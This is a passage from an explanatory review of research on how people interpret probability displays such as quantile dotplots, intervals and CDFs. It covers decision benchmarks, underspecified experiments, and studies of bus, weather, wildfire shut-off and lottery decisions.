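The two losses have different remedies. The participant who flips a coin needs a display that is easier to read, or a reason to read it. The participant who applies the rule backwards can already read the display but needs help turning a forecast into an action.

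In this framework, optimisation loss includes both failing to combine the display correctly with what one already knew and choosing badly afterwards. Hullman, Kale and Hartline propose a finer division, with a separate loss for each of their four stages from prior beliefs to action. They expect that measuring these losses separately will usually require extra questions or further benchmarks, and they do not settle when it is possible.

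Researchers also have to estimate how participants' choices vary with the cases, usually with a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and for the order of the trials. If the model overfits the sample, the estimated losses will be wrong.

### What participants must be told

The benchmark shows how much better people could have done, but the shortfall may not be their fault. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, by Hullman, Kale and Hartline, argues that researchers can call a decision biased only if an ideal decision maker could have worked out the best response from what the participants were given. Otherwise, the participants may have interpreted the task differently than the researchers did.

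They illustrate this with an imaginary experiment on election forecasts. Each participant supports an assigned party, sees forecasts for ten elections as a table, a static graphic or an animated one, and chooses whether to vote in each election. Voting is free, and the participant earns $0.25 whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. The imaginary researchers find that the closeness of the race affects the choice to vote most strongly in the group that saw the animation, and conclude that the animation leads to better voting decisions.

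The simulation doesn't count the participant's vote, so voting and not voting always pay the same and neither can be a mistake. The instructions don't make this clear, and some participants will assume that their vote counts, as it would in a real election. Differences between the displays might then reflect different guesses about the rules.

Charging $0.25 to vote would make never voting the correct answer. If the researchers also explained how the simulation works, the number of votes would mainly reflect how many people had misunderstood. A decision problem can therefore be fully specified and still be useless for answering the researchers' question.

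Not telling participants how common each state is can cause the same problem. In a version of their flight-booking example, participants see a computer model's prediction of whether the flight will be late. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, for late and punctual flights alike, and that booking a late flight is as bad as declining a punctual one. If one flight in ten is late, a flight predicted to be late has only a 31% chance of being late, so the participant should book anyway. If half of all flights are late, the chance is 80% and the participant should decline. The hypothetical researchers never reveal how common delays are, and they describe the confidence figure shown with each prediction too vaguely for it to make up for the omission, so they can't fault participants for relying on the model too much.

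A display that directly gives the probability of each outcome avoids this problem. A seller who sees the correct allocation rule doesn't need to know how often the experimenter used each kind of rival. The experimenter must still explain the available actions and how they will be scored.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline also want researchers to use the same scoring rule for payment and analysis. In the salting example, suppose the experimenter pays participants for correctly predicting whether there will be frost. The chance of frost is always below 50%, so the best prediction is "no frost" every time. If the experimenter analyses these predictions as salting decisions, with costs of 100 and 10, half of them will look like mistakes.

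They checked 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice, published between 2018 and 2021, against their standard. The framework applied to 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 (26%) gave participants enough information to find the best answer in at least one condition, and only 7 used the same scoring rule for payment and analysis throughout. The rate may differ for studies of probability displays, many of which show participants the relevant chances.

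Even when an experiment is underspecified, researchers who assign people to displays at random can conclude that the display caused a difference in accuracy, but not that the less accurate group was biased. More recent researchers have responded to the criticism. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), for example, describes an experiment with stated incentives, an explicit decision threshold, and comprehension checks before the first trial.

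### Limits of the standard

The baseline assumes that participants know how the cases are generated, but in many display experiments researchers don't tell them. With the salting forecast, participants can still reach the benchmark, because they can work out the chance of frost from each display on its own. But someone who ignored the display would not know that never salting is better than always salting, and could easily fall below the baseline.

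Wu and colleagues defend the baseline as a test of whether people used the display, not as a prediction of how they would behave without it. Random guessing would be too easy to beat, because someone who never looked at the display could do better by always choosing one sensible action. Participants who get feedback after each trial may also discover such an action on their own.

Choices between two actions reveal little about beliefs. The participant in the table who salts unless the standard deviation is 2 may have trouble reading the forecasts and be unable to distinguish a standard deviation of 3 from one of 4. Or they may read every forecast perfectly but choose poorly, salting whenever frost is more than 3% likely. Both problems produce the same choices, so the framework assigns the whole loss to belief.

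Whenever participants with two options beat the baseline, their measured optimisation loss is zero. If changing every "salt" to "don't salt" would have improved their score, then never salting would have scored higher than they did. But never salting can't score above the baseline, which they beat. The same argument applies to changing every "don't salt" to "salt".

Wu and colleagues recommend offering more actions or asking for beliefs directly. If the participant in the table had reported chances of frost of 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% and 15.9%, we would know that the loss came from how they chose. The experimenter should reward such reports with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they believe. When Wu and colleagues reanalyzed a fantasy-sports experiment, they used a separate probability question to look for losses that the yes-or-no hiring decisions could not reveal.

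The framework also needs cases that vary and answers that a researcher can score. If everyone sees the same forecast once, the baseline equals the benchmark and there is no value of information to measure. A researcher can't score emotional reactions to a chart because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

The ideal decision maker can be a useful benchmark even if nobody performs as well. A common objection is that people don't reason this way, but Wu and colleagues don't claim that they do. The choice of scoring rule is harder to justify. Kale observes that most fully specified experiments impose a utility function through instructions and payments instead of investigating what people want. Bancilhon, Padilla and Ottley ask whether a display should push people towards the highest expected value, given that people differ in how much risk they are willing to take.

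An experimenter who scores bids by expected payoff will count the risk-averse seller's bid of about 101 as a loss, although it is the best bid by that seller's own standard. The experimenter can measure the seller's attitude to risk separately, or pay in a way that gives the seller no reason to be cautious. Otherwise, some of the measured optimisation loss may reflect the seller's preference rather than a mistake.

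## How people read probability displays

Before people can use a probability display to make a choice, they must form a belief from it about what may happen. They make several typical mistakes at this step, though a mistaken belief does not always lead to a bad choice.

### Ranges mistaken for certain values

*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes the deterministic construal error, in which people mistake a picture of uncertainty for a picture of some definite quantity. One of the paper's displays gave 41°F as the best forecast of the day's high temperature, with a bracket from 38°F to 44°F. The key, which Joslyn and Savelli (2022) later corrected in a *Corrigendum*, gave an 80% chance that the high would fall in that range. A reader who skips the key might take 44°F and 38°F as firm predictions of the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

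The cone on a hurricane map widens because forecasters are less sure where the storm will be later on. In an experiment that Joslyn and Savelli review, people who saw a cone wrongly inferred that the damage would increase over time, while people who saw a single predicted path did not.

People who make this error may know that forecasts are uncertain but not recognise the uncertainty in the picture. Joslyn and Savelli had found earlier that people who see a single predicted temperature expect the real one to differ, and rightly expect less accuracy for days further ahead. Few experiments can detect the problem, because researchers usually tell participants at the start that the chart shows uncertainty. Someone who sees the same chart in a weather app isn't told this, so these formats may be harder to understand in daily life than in the laboratory.

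Readers who recognise an interval still have to guess how the probability is distributed within it. In another study that Joslyn and Savelli review, most people assumed roughly a bell curve, but those with weak numerical skills assumed a flatter shape. Fygenson and colleagues cite evidence that readers also wrongly treat values inside the boundary as more likely than values just outside it. In the auction example, the 95% interval for the rival's bids starts at 90.4, but the seller's win probability barely changes there, from 97.7% with a bid of 90 to 97.1% with a bid of 91.

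Colour can also cause misreadings. When people ranked the colours of the former US terrorism alert scale from most to least threatening, 57.8% chose an order that conflicted with the official one, according to Joslyn and Savelli. People agree much more about differences in brightness or saturation. A utility heatmap that runs through several hues is therefore more likely to be misread than one that uses lighter and darker shades of a single hue.

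### Averages mistaken for individual outcomes

Confidence intervals and prediction intervals can look identical on a chart but mean different things. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely researchers have estimated an average, while a 95% prediction interval shows how much individual outcomes vary around it. Collecting more data narrows the confidence interval but barely changes the width of the prediction interval.

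*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared confidence intervals, which show uncertainty about the average, with prediction intervals, which show how much individual outcomes vary. Participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it than those who saw prediction intervals. In a second experiment, rescaling the chart's axis reduced the error, but prediction intervals and hypothetical outcome plots reduced it more. People who saw only the uncertainty about the average also underestimated how much individual outcomes vary.

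*An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments in which even experts confused the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes.

How much this mistake matters depends on the decision. Suppose the seller has 400 of the rival's past bids, with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 10. The confidence interval for the mean runs from about 109 to 111. A seller who took this for the range of individual bids would bid about 108.8 and expect to win 99% of the time, when the true win probability is 55%. Yet this bid has an expected payoff of 13.0, or 94% of the maximum, because the expected payoff changes little near the best bid.

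### A chance of winning mistaken for a share of the vote

Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*. Readers can easily mistake these figures for predicted vote shares, and a candidate who gets 70% of the vote wins by a landslide.

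A candidate's probability of winning can be far from their expected vote share. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of a two-way vote, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the candidate's chance of getting more than half is 84%. If better polls reduce the standard deviation to 1 point, the chance rises to 98%, although the expected result is still 52 to 48.

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which win-probability forecasts confused many people, made them more certain of the outcome and reduced turnout. Pew Research Center, where Messing worked at the time, reports that the forecasts can give the impression that one candidate will win more decisively. Misreading may not explain all of the fall in turnout, because a voter who correctly understands that one side has a 90% chance of winning may also decide that voting isn't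 worth the trouble.

### Distance between averages, without the spread

Readers comparing two uncertain quantities have to judge the distance between them relative to their spread. In a 2015 study of hypothetical outcome plots, Hullman and colleagues showed 96 people the average concentrations of two chemicals in sea water, with bars covering 95% of the measurements. Chemical B was more plentiful in about 75% of the samples. More than half of the viewers underestimated this share by about 50 percentage points, with most answers around 20% or 25%.

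Kale and colleagues studied how people compare two distributions and what they then decide. In a fantasy-sports task, participants saw the distributions of a team's predicted scores with and without a new player. They first estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player than without. This is the probability of superiority, a measure of effect size (how large a difference is relative to the variation around it). They then decided whether to pay for the player, and learned whether their team had won a simulated game. Only their decisions affected their bonus.

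The analysis covered 622 people, each of whom saw one of four formats: 95% intervals, density plots, quantile dotplots with 20 dots, or hypothetical outcome plots. Each person judged 16 charts with vertical lines marking the means and 16 without. The charts combined eight probabilities of superiority, from 55% to 95%, with a narrow or a wide spread.

All the charts had the same horizontal scale, which made the distance between the two distributions a misleading guide. With the wide spread, a player with a 74% probability of superiority, who is barely worth hiring, raises the average score by about 9.6 points. With the narrow spread, a much better player, at 95%, raises it by only 8.2 points. Someone who looked only at the distance would prefer the first player.

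Participants underestimated the effect size with every format. The errors in this table are averages for the charts without marked means. The last two columns cover the 442 people who gave informative descriptions of how they used the charts.

| Format | Error in estimates (percentage points) | Described only distance | Judged the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot | 8.6 | 58% | 42% |
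| Density plot | 12.4 | 62% | 30% |
| Hypothetical outcome plot | 14.0 | 64% | 41% |
| 95% interval | 14.8 | 65% | 30% |

Marking the means hardly mattered for the estimates, changing the average error by no more than about 1.5 percentage points.

Hiring decisions depended strongly on the spread. With the narrow spread, participants were close to unbiased on average. With the wide spread and no marked means, they were more likely than not to hire once the chance of winning reached about 72%, although hiring pays on average only above 81.5%. Marking the means added about 2 percentage points to this bias. Both results would be expected if people judge by the distance between the distributions, which is greater when the spread is wide.

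Density plots without marked means led to the least biased decisions overall, although quantile dotplots led to the most accurate estimates. Dotplots with means did about as well as those density plots on bias when the spread was narrow, and intervals without means did about as well when it was wide. Participants who saw dotplots responded to slightly smaller differences between players, but the formats differed by only about 1 percentage point on this measure.

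When describing their methods, 62% of participants mentioned the distance between the distributions but not their spread. Only 8% mentioned judging distance relative to spread. About 36% judged the chance of winning by looking at how much of a distribution lay beyond the score needed to win. Some people used more than one method, and 29% switched methods during the task.

Few people used the best method available. In a hypothetical outcome plot, the probability of superiority is the share of frames in which the team scores more with the new player, but only 16% of those who saw this format reported counting such frames. People also found it hard to stop relying on means once they had seen them marked. Of the 67 who started with the marks and relied on them, 44 tried to estimate the means by eye after the marks were removed.

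These descriptions leave out anything people did unknowingly, and spread does affect decisions in some tasks. In the second experiment of *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants saw quantile dotplots of overnight low temperatures and made more cautious decisions when the dots were more spread out. The spread influenced them more than a statement of the forecasters' confidence did. However, they had only one forecast to consider, while participants in the fantasy-sports task had to compare two distributions.

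### Poor estimates and good decisions

Kale and colleagues suggested that people may use different rules of thumb to estimate an effect and to act on it. Another possibility, which goes back to Kahneman and Tversky, is that people perceive a probability correctly but weight it differently when they choose. Kale and colleagues also acknowledged that participants may have been less careful with their estimates because only their decisions earned money.

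Wu and colleagues reanalysed the experiment with their rational-agent framework. They calculated a rational baseline of 1.57 million game dollars per decision and a rational benchmark of 1.77 million, so the value of information was 0.20 million. The participants' paid decisions scored above the baseline and fairly close to the benchmark.

This is consistent with the bias towards hiring, because people who hire a little too readily mostly make mistakes near the threshold, which cost little. Hiring a player who brings the chance of winning to 77% loses an average of $0.14 million compared with not hiring. Turning down a player who would bring it to 95% loses $0.43 million.

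Wu and colleagues then calculated how participants would have scored if they had acted on their own estimates. In this experiment, every probability of superiority corresponds to exactly one chance of winning, so a participant acting on their estimate would hire only if it was above 74%. These decisions would have scored worse than the participants' real ones and closer to the baseline.

The estimates nevertheless contained much of the information needed for a good decision. Suppose someone answers 65% whenever the truth is 80%, and 55% whenever the truth is 65%. Taken literally, neither answer justifies hiring, but they still distinguish the two players. The calibrated score, which measures how useful the estimates would be to an ideal decision maker, was considerably higher than their score when taken literally. Given the information in the estimates, the participants' real decisions were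 nearly the best possible. In the framework's terms, the poor estimates reflected considerable optimisation loss as well as belief loss.

It now seems that participants could tell good players from bad ones and used this when they chose, but had trouble expressing it as a probability of superiority. The errors in their estimates had originally looked like evidence that they misunderstood the charts. The question was probably part of the difficulty. The decision depended on the chance of winning, which was easier to read from the charts because a line marked the score needed to win. Wu and colleagues argue that asking how much the chance of winning improved would have made a better comparison.

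Kale and colleagues' explanations could still be correct, but the experiment supports them less than it appeared to, because the two tasks involved different quantities. Quantile dotplots also did best on the calibrated scores, with the smallest belief loss. Hypothetical outcome plots had the largest, perhaps because people stopped watching before they had seen enough frames. So dotplots conveyed the most information about the players, although they did not lead to the least biased hiring.

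Asking people for a numerical estimate may also change how they think. Bancilhon and Ottley (2020), in *Did You Get The Gist Of It?*, argue that it pushes people into analytical reasoning, whereas in real life they mostly rely on the gist, a rough impression of what the numbers mean. If so, a test of numerical estimates could rank displays differently from a test of ordinary decisions. However, this is a position paper and does not test the idea experimentally.

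### Judging and choosing from the same charts

When the same person makes an estimate and then a decision, the estimate can influence the decision, which makes the two hard to compare. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by giving the same charts and options to two separate groups. One group answered "What is the best option?" and the other answered "What do you choose?"

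There were always five options. In the sports scenario, participants could pick one of four players, each with a cost, a prize and a chance of winning, or do nothing. In the humanitarian scenario, a fictitious country at war could pay one of four organisations to bring supplies to orphans, or wait for help from its neighbours. Everyone completed 18 trials, with the chances shown as quantile dotplots, density plots or plain bars whose length gave the exact probability. Oral and colleagues scored each answer by its expected payoff, from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best:

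accuracy = (expected payoff of the chosen option − lowest expected payoff) ÷ (highest expected payoff − lowest expected payoff)

In the first experiment, 142 people judged and 158 chose, and the two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy. Many participants had perfect scores, so Oral and colleagues made the options harder to tell apart and repeated the experiment with 146 judges and 155 choosers. The choosers were then somewhat more accurate, and the evidence for this was clearest in the humanitarian scenario and for the probability bars. The judges picked the do-nothing option more often, which may account for much of the difference.

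The judges and the choosers described similar strategies. In the second experiment, 34% of judges and 37% of choosers said they had balanced the probabilities against the costs and profits. In both experiments, people who took longer tended to be more accurate, but the correlations were weak, between 0.18 and 0.30.

Oral and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot safely substitute judgments for decisions. The evidence is modest because the effects were not large, they appeared in only one of the two experiments, and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. Participants received no bonus for good answers, so choosing had no more financial consequence than judging. An earlier experiment about buying houses, which they discuss, found the opposite. People who chose for themselves were less accurate than people who advised a client.

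The experiment also addresses a narrower question than the fantasy-sports study. Both groups had to combine probabilities with costs and prizes, so the comparison tests how the question's wording affects the answer, not whether people who read a probability correctly go on to use it well.

### Changing a chart to suggest the right reading

If people misread a chart because of how it looks, changing its design may help. Fygenson and colleagues study this using the idea of affordances, the actions that an object's design encourages. In pilot studies with 601 people, they asked participants how they had compared two normal distributions. People who saw density plots often compared the curves' heights, widths or slopes, while those who saw quantile dotplots mostly counted dots.

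When two curves cover the same area, readers can answer some questions correctly either by comparing heights or by counting. When the designer has drawn the curves at the same height, comparing heights no longer works, but counting still does.

The croissant chart is meant to encourage counting while keeping the smooth outline of a density plot. The designer cuts the area under the curve into vertical slices of equal probability and puts one dot in each. The gaps between the slices are thin so that the distribution still looks continuous.

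Fygenson and colleagues tested four displays with 808 people: density plots, quantile dotplots with 20 dots, and croissant charts with 10 or 20 slices. They drew each display at either equal areas or equal heights, and split participants equally among the eight versions. Participants compared eight pairs of distributions and said which of two chemicals was more likely to be present at or below a given concentration. In each pair, one distribution had a standard deviation of 5, and the other's was 2, 3, 4 or 4.5.

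With density plots, the odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times as high when the plots were scaled to equal areas as when they were scaled to equal heights. If half the readers were right with equal heights, about 78% would be right with equal areas. For dotplots, the scaling made no reliable difference.

At equal heights, the 20-slice croissant chart roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with the density plot. With dotplots, the odds were between 4 and 10 times those of the density plot for the first three pairs, but only about 0.4 times for standard deviations of 4.5 and 5. The dots stack in columns, and a small change in spread barely moves them, so counting them often doesn't reveal the difference. Readers of the croissant charts could also judge how far into a slice the given concentration fell.

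Croissant charts led fewer people to count than their designers had hoped. In written explanations, 68% of people who saw dotplots described counting, compared with 33% for 20-slice croissant charts, 23% for 10-slice ones, and nobody for density plots. People still lost accuracy with croissant charts at equal heights, and the loss was not reliably smaller than with density plots.

The correct answer was always the distribution with the smaller standard deviation, so someone who picked the narrower shape every time would have scored 100% without understanding probability. Participants also had no payoffs to consider, so the experiment tested how well they read the charts, not how well they made decisions.

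## Experiments on bus, weather and gambling decisions

Researchers have tested whether people make good decisions with displays of probability, as well as whether they read them correctly. Participants use a display to make choices, which are then scored, in tasks whose outcomes depend on traffic, wind or a random draw. Participants have no opponents, so a correct probability stays correct whatever other people do. Displays should therefore be most likely to improve decisions in tasks like these.

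### Choosing when to reach the bus stop

Kay and colleagues found that people estimated probabilities somewhat more precisely with quantile dotplots than with density plots, but did not test whether the dotplots also improved their decisions. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). They gave 408 people a modified version of OneBusAway, an app that predicts bus arrivals, and randomly assigned each person to one of ten displays.

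The control display gave only the most likely arrival time, as many transit apps do. Three text displays each gave a time and the chance (60%, 85% or 99%) that the bus would arrive then or later. The others were an interval plot, density plots with and without a marked interval, quantile dotplots with 20 or 50 dots, and a CDF plot. Fernandes and colleagues used the complementary form of the CDF because it shows what riders mainly want to know, which is the chance at each minute that the bus has yet to come.

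Each participant made 40 decisions about when to be at the stop, all in the same scenario, which was one of three. They earned coins for time spent enjoying themselves before leaving and for time at their destination, and lost coins for time waiting. Fernandes and colleagues based the amounts on a survey of ten regular bus riders.

| Scenario | Coins per minute before leaving | Coins per minute at the destination | Coins lost per minute of waiting |
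|---|---|---|---|
| Television, then brunch with friends | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Festival, then home | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Museum, then home | 8 | 17 | 17 |

In the brunch scenario, each extra minute at home is worth 22 coins, because the rider earns 8 coins and avoids losing 14 by waiting at the stop. Missing the bus costs at least 420 coins, because the next one comes about half an hour later. The rider should stop delaying once another minute would raise the chance of missing the bus by more than about 5 percentage points, or somewhat less if the lost time at brunch is included. This point is where the curve on the CDF plot begins to fall steeply, and it is about the first minute that contains two or three dots on a 50-dot plot.

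After each decision, the software drew an arrival time at random and told participants what had happened and how many coins they had won or lost. At the end, it converted the coins into a bonus of $0.96 to $2.40, on top of a base payment of $1.25. Fernandes and colleagues scored each decision as a share of the optimal payoff.

By the last trial, people with the 50-dot plot, the CDF or the 20-dot plot were doing best. According to the paper's abstract, people with the 50-dot plot averaged 97% of the optimal payoff, 5 percentage points more than the control group (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). The results section gives about 95% for the three best formats. Decisions with the 50-dot plot were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, about 4 points less than in the control group.

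Much of this advantage came from practice. With the best formats, average scores rose by about 5 percentage points over the 40 trials, while people with the control display or the 85% text hardly improved. The advantage would presumably be smaller for someone opening such an app for the first time.

The 99% and 60% text displays did nearly as well as the 20-dot plot, but the 85% text did no better than the control. The 99% text had practically the same average as the dot plot, although its users' decisions varied slightly more. Fernandes and colleagues note that a text display gives only one point on the distribution, so riders cannot easily adapt it to a situation that calls for more or less caution. They see no reason to expect 99% or 60% always to work better than 85%.

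### The bus results against a baseline

Wu and colleagues reanalysed the experiment with their rational-agent framework. They first calculated the rational baseline, which here is the payoff from always choosing the same well-judged time without looking at the display.

| Scenario | Best fixed time (coins) | Best use of the display (coins) | Value of information (coins) | Fixed time as a share of the optimum |
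|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch | 1,078.7 | 1,171.8 | 93.1 | 92.1% |
| Festival | 767.5 | 852.0 | 84.6 | 90.1% |
| Museum | 1,850.2 | 1,919.4 | 69.3 | 96.4% |

The shares are high mainly because participants received most of their coins almost regardless of what they chose, as with the fixed payment in the salting example. In the museum scenario, participants could earn 17 coins per minute for up to 120 minutes at home, or up to 2,040 coins.

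The 97% result is less impressive against this baseline, but the displays still differ. Averaged over the three scenarios, using a fixed time earns about 93% of the optimum, which leaves 7 percentage points to gain from the display. By the original figures, the control group finished at about 92% and so gained nothing. People with the 50-dot plot gained roughly 30% of those 7 points if their true average was 95%, and nearly 60% if it was 97%. The comparison is rough because Fernandes and colleagues pooled the scenarios.

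The original rankings used only the last trial. When Wu and colleagues estimated what participants earned over all the trials, the order changed considerably. The 60% text came first in the brunch and festival scenarios, and the 85% text, which had been last in the original ranking, came first in the museum scenario. In the same three scenarios, the 50-dot plot ranked fourth, fourth and eighth, and the CDF ranked sixth, fifth and second.

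Practice may explain part of the change, because people may need several trials to learn how to act on a CDF, whereas a sentence that names a suitable time is useful from the first trial. But practice can't explain all of it, because in the original analysis the 50-dot plot was ahead in the early trials too.

The reanalysis has a serious weakness of its own. Wu and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the expected payoffs in the original data, even with additional materials. Their figures came within 100 coins of the originals, but the entire value of information is only 69 to 93 coins, so an error of that size could easily change the displays' ranking. They also based their scores on a statistical model of when participants chose to arrive, and a different model might give a different ranking.

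The split between belief loss and optimisation loss suggests that participants had more trouble choosing the right time than telling the forecasts apart. Their choices reflected at least 61% of the available information in every scenario and with every display, except for the control display in the festival scenario (47%). Most of the remaining loss was optimisation loss, meaning that participants responded to differences between the forecasts but chose times systematically too early or too late.

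The 20-dot plot had the second-lowest belief loss in all three scenarios. CDF users lost little in optimisation, possibly because the best time to arrive corresponds to a visible bend in the curve. Their total scores were only middling in two scenarios, so they must have lost more by failing to tell the forecasts apart. People with interval plots had the largest optimisation losses, and in the museum scenario they scored slightly below the baseline. The original analysis also ranked intervals near the bottom.

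The control display showed only the average arrival time, but this gave an ideal reader all the information they needed. Every forecast in the experiment had a different average, so someone who knew the full set could identify the whole distribution from the average alone. Real participants would have had to learn the set over many trials, so showing uncertainty helped by sparing them that work.

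The evidence supports a weaker form of the original claim. After some practice, people who saw a dotplot or a CDF chose better and more consistent times than the control group, who saw only the most likely arrival time. This part of the claim has the best support because Fernandes and colleagues assigned displays at random and registered their analysis in advance. The evidence that either format is better than a well-chosen sentence is weak, and it is unclear how a designer would know which sentence to choose.

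### Weather forecasts with and without probabilities

Weather forecasters usually give the public a single value, such as tonight's expected low, and people must guess how far off it might be. Fernandes and colleagues cite experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people who also saw the forecast's uncertainty made more economically sensible decisions than people who saw only the single value. They cite another experiment that found the same result when participants made decisions as a city administrator facing possible bad weather.

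LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested several ways of expressing uncertainty in laboratory tasks based on real weather and climate decisions. Non-experts consistently made better decisions when forecasts included uncertainty estimates, although the most effective wording varied with the situation. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* draws a similar conclusion about numerical probabilities, but reports only "some evidence" of similar advantages for graphics.

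Many of these tasks resemble the car-park example. LeClerc observes that such choices involve only losses, and that people facing losses tend to gamble. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 72% of participants chose to save 200 of 600 people for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the experimenters described the first option as 400 certain deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

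A person can therefore read a risk correctly and still decline to pay for protection. LeClerc suggests this may be one reason people disregard warnings. As Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents did not follow mandatory evacuation orders. People also tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, and repeated false alarms may lead them to underestimate how likely an event is.

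One alternative is for forecasters to use the probability to recommend an action, without showing the number. At a meteorologists' conference in 2013, a general in the US Army Corps of Engineers asked for "less data and more decision-level information". But a single recommendation cannot suit everyone. Advice to salt once the chance of frost reaches 9% is right only for people whose losses from frost are about ten times the cost of salting.

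Intervals avoid this problem by leaving the decision to the user. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments with forecasts that gave upper and lower limits for the temperature and the probability that it would fall between them. People who saw the intervals were better at recognising unreliable forecasts, expected a narrower range of temperatures and were more decisive than people who saw a single value.

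People who see a single value without guidance may imagine errors much larger than the real ones, and an interval can correct this. That could explain why showing uncertainty made people expect less of it. Greater decisiveness or confidence does not by itself show that people made better decisions.

The form of the interval also matters. Fernandes and colleagues cite Savelli and Joslyn's work as a reason to think that words may be less likely than pictures to cause the deterministic construal error. Experience with forecasts may matter more than format. In a test of ice-thickness forecasts, the format did not consistently affect decisions, although it affected how much uncertainty people inferred. Experts made more economically rational decisions than non-experts.

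### Shutting off the power in high winds

In areas prone to wildfires, electricity companies sometimes shut off a circuit before strong winds can blow branches into the lines. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) reports three experiments in which members of the public made this decision. They saw a line chart of the wind speed over the past hour and a forecast for the next, with a shaded band showing the central 50% of possible speeds. Their task was to keep the power on unless the risk of wind above 50 mph was too great.

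Participants earned 5 cents for each action that turned out to be correct. Every shut-off cost them 2 cents, and leaving the power on in winds above 50 mph cost them 10 cents. If p is the chance that the wind exceeds 50 mph, leaving the power on pays 5 − 15p cents on average and shutting it off pays 5p − 2. These are equal when p is 35%.

The first experiment, with 296 people, tested whether stating the forecasters' confidence would change these decisions. Some charts included a line of text saying that confidence was low or high, and others did not.

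| Chance of wind above 50 mph | Average pay with power on (cents) | Average pay with power off (cents) | Better action | Effect of low confidence on shut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.25 | −1.75 | Leave on | No clear change |
| 25% | 1.25 | −0.75 | Leave on | More |
| 50% | −2.50 | 0.50 | Shut off | Fewer |
| 75% | −6.25 | 1.75 | Shut off | Fewer |
| 95% | −9.25 | 2.75 | Shut off | No clear change |

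Low confidence moved people towards the worse action at all three levels of risk where it had a clear effect. High confidence made little difference, except that it slightly increased shut-offs when the risk was 95%.

Participants might have had good reason to discount a forecast that its own makers doubted, and could reasonably have shut off the power at a stated risk of 25% if they suspected the real risk was above 35%. The fall in shut-offs at 50% and 75% is harder to justify. The average risk across the trials was about 42%, so even someone who ignored the chart and relied on that average should have shut off the power. A desire to be safe can't explain the fall either, because it would have led to more shut-offs. The researchers conclude that the forecasters' low confidence made people less certain about what the forecast called for.

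In the other two experiments, the researchers replaced or supplemented the text with blur, transparency or colour, first in icons beside the forecast and then on the band itself. Most of these versions affected decisions much as the text did. Transparent icons and a dark fog around the band had larger effects when the risk was low and smaller ones when it was high. Participants strongly associated the red, yellow and green versions with danger, so some may have reacted to a sense of danger rather than to the forecasters' confidence.

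Every chart showed an interval, so the experiments don't test whether showing the statistical spread improved decisions. But the choice of interval probably helped. The wind has a 25% chance of exceeding the top of a central 50% band, so someone who shuts off the power whenever the band crosses the 50 mph line acts when the risk is above 25%. That is the right decision at every level of risk in the experiment. With a 95% band, the same person would act whenever the risk exceeded 2.5%, which is far too cautious for these payments.

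In earlier experiments with a similar task, people made more cautious decisions with 95% intervals than with 50% intervals. As with the bus texts, an interval or a single stated probability can support good decisions when it happens to suit the stakes, but may mislead people when the stakes change. Experienced grid operators in such experiments tolerated much less risk than the public, so an interval that suits one group may not suit the other.

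### Charts and the willingness to gamble

*Let's Gamble* tested whether the shape of a chart affects how people bet. Bancilhon and colleagues assigned 300 people to see the chances of winning as an icon array, a pie chart, a bar, a circle or triangle with part of its area filled, or plain text. Each person considered 25 lotteries with chances from 5% to 95% and prizes of up to $1.50.

For each lottery, participants saw a list of 20 guaranteed amounts and marked where they began to prefer the money to the lottery. This gives the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a person considers as good as the lottery. The software picked one row of each list at random and paid participants according to their choice in that row, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

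Bancilhon and colleagues measured attitude to risk with the relative risk premium:

relative risk premium = (expected payoff − certainty equivalent) ÷ expected payoff

A positive premium means caution, a negative one means risk-seeking, and zero means indifference to risk. In every group, people gambled too readily when the chance of winning was small and were too cautious when it was large. Only the circle and triangle groups differed reliably from the text group. Their median premiums were −0.05 and −0.66, while those of the other four groups were between 0 and 0.03.

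The icon array had a median of exactly zero, and Bancilhon and colleagues conclude that it led to the most economically rational decisions. However, the median over all the lotteries can also be zero if people gamble too much on some and are too cautious on others, and the curves they fitted suggest that this happened. The last two columns give the values of those curves at the smallest and largest chances.

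| Format | Median premium | Fitted premium at a 5% chance | Fitted premium at a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon array | 0.00 | −2.56 | 0.48 |
| Pie chart | 0.02 | −2.37 | 0.47 |
| Bar | 0.03 | −1.94 | 0.49 |
| Circle | −0.05 | −2.26 | 0.39 |
| Triangle | −0.66 | −2.51 | 0.09 |
| Text | 0.02 | −1.81 | 0.39 |

On these curves, people shown icon arrays were further from indifference than people shown text at both ends of the range. But the curves explain only 18% to 25% of the variation in premiums, and they contradict the paper's description elsewhere of the icon group as more cautious than the text group at 5%. The evidence that icon arrays improved the decisions is therefore weak.

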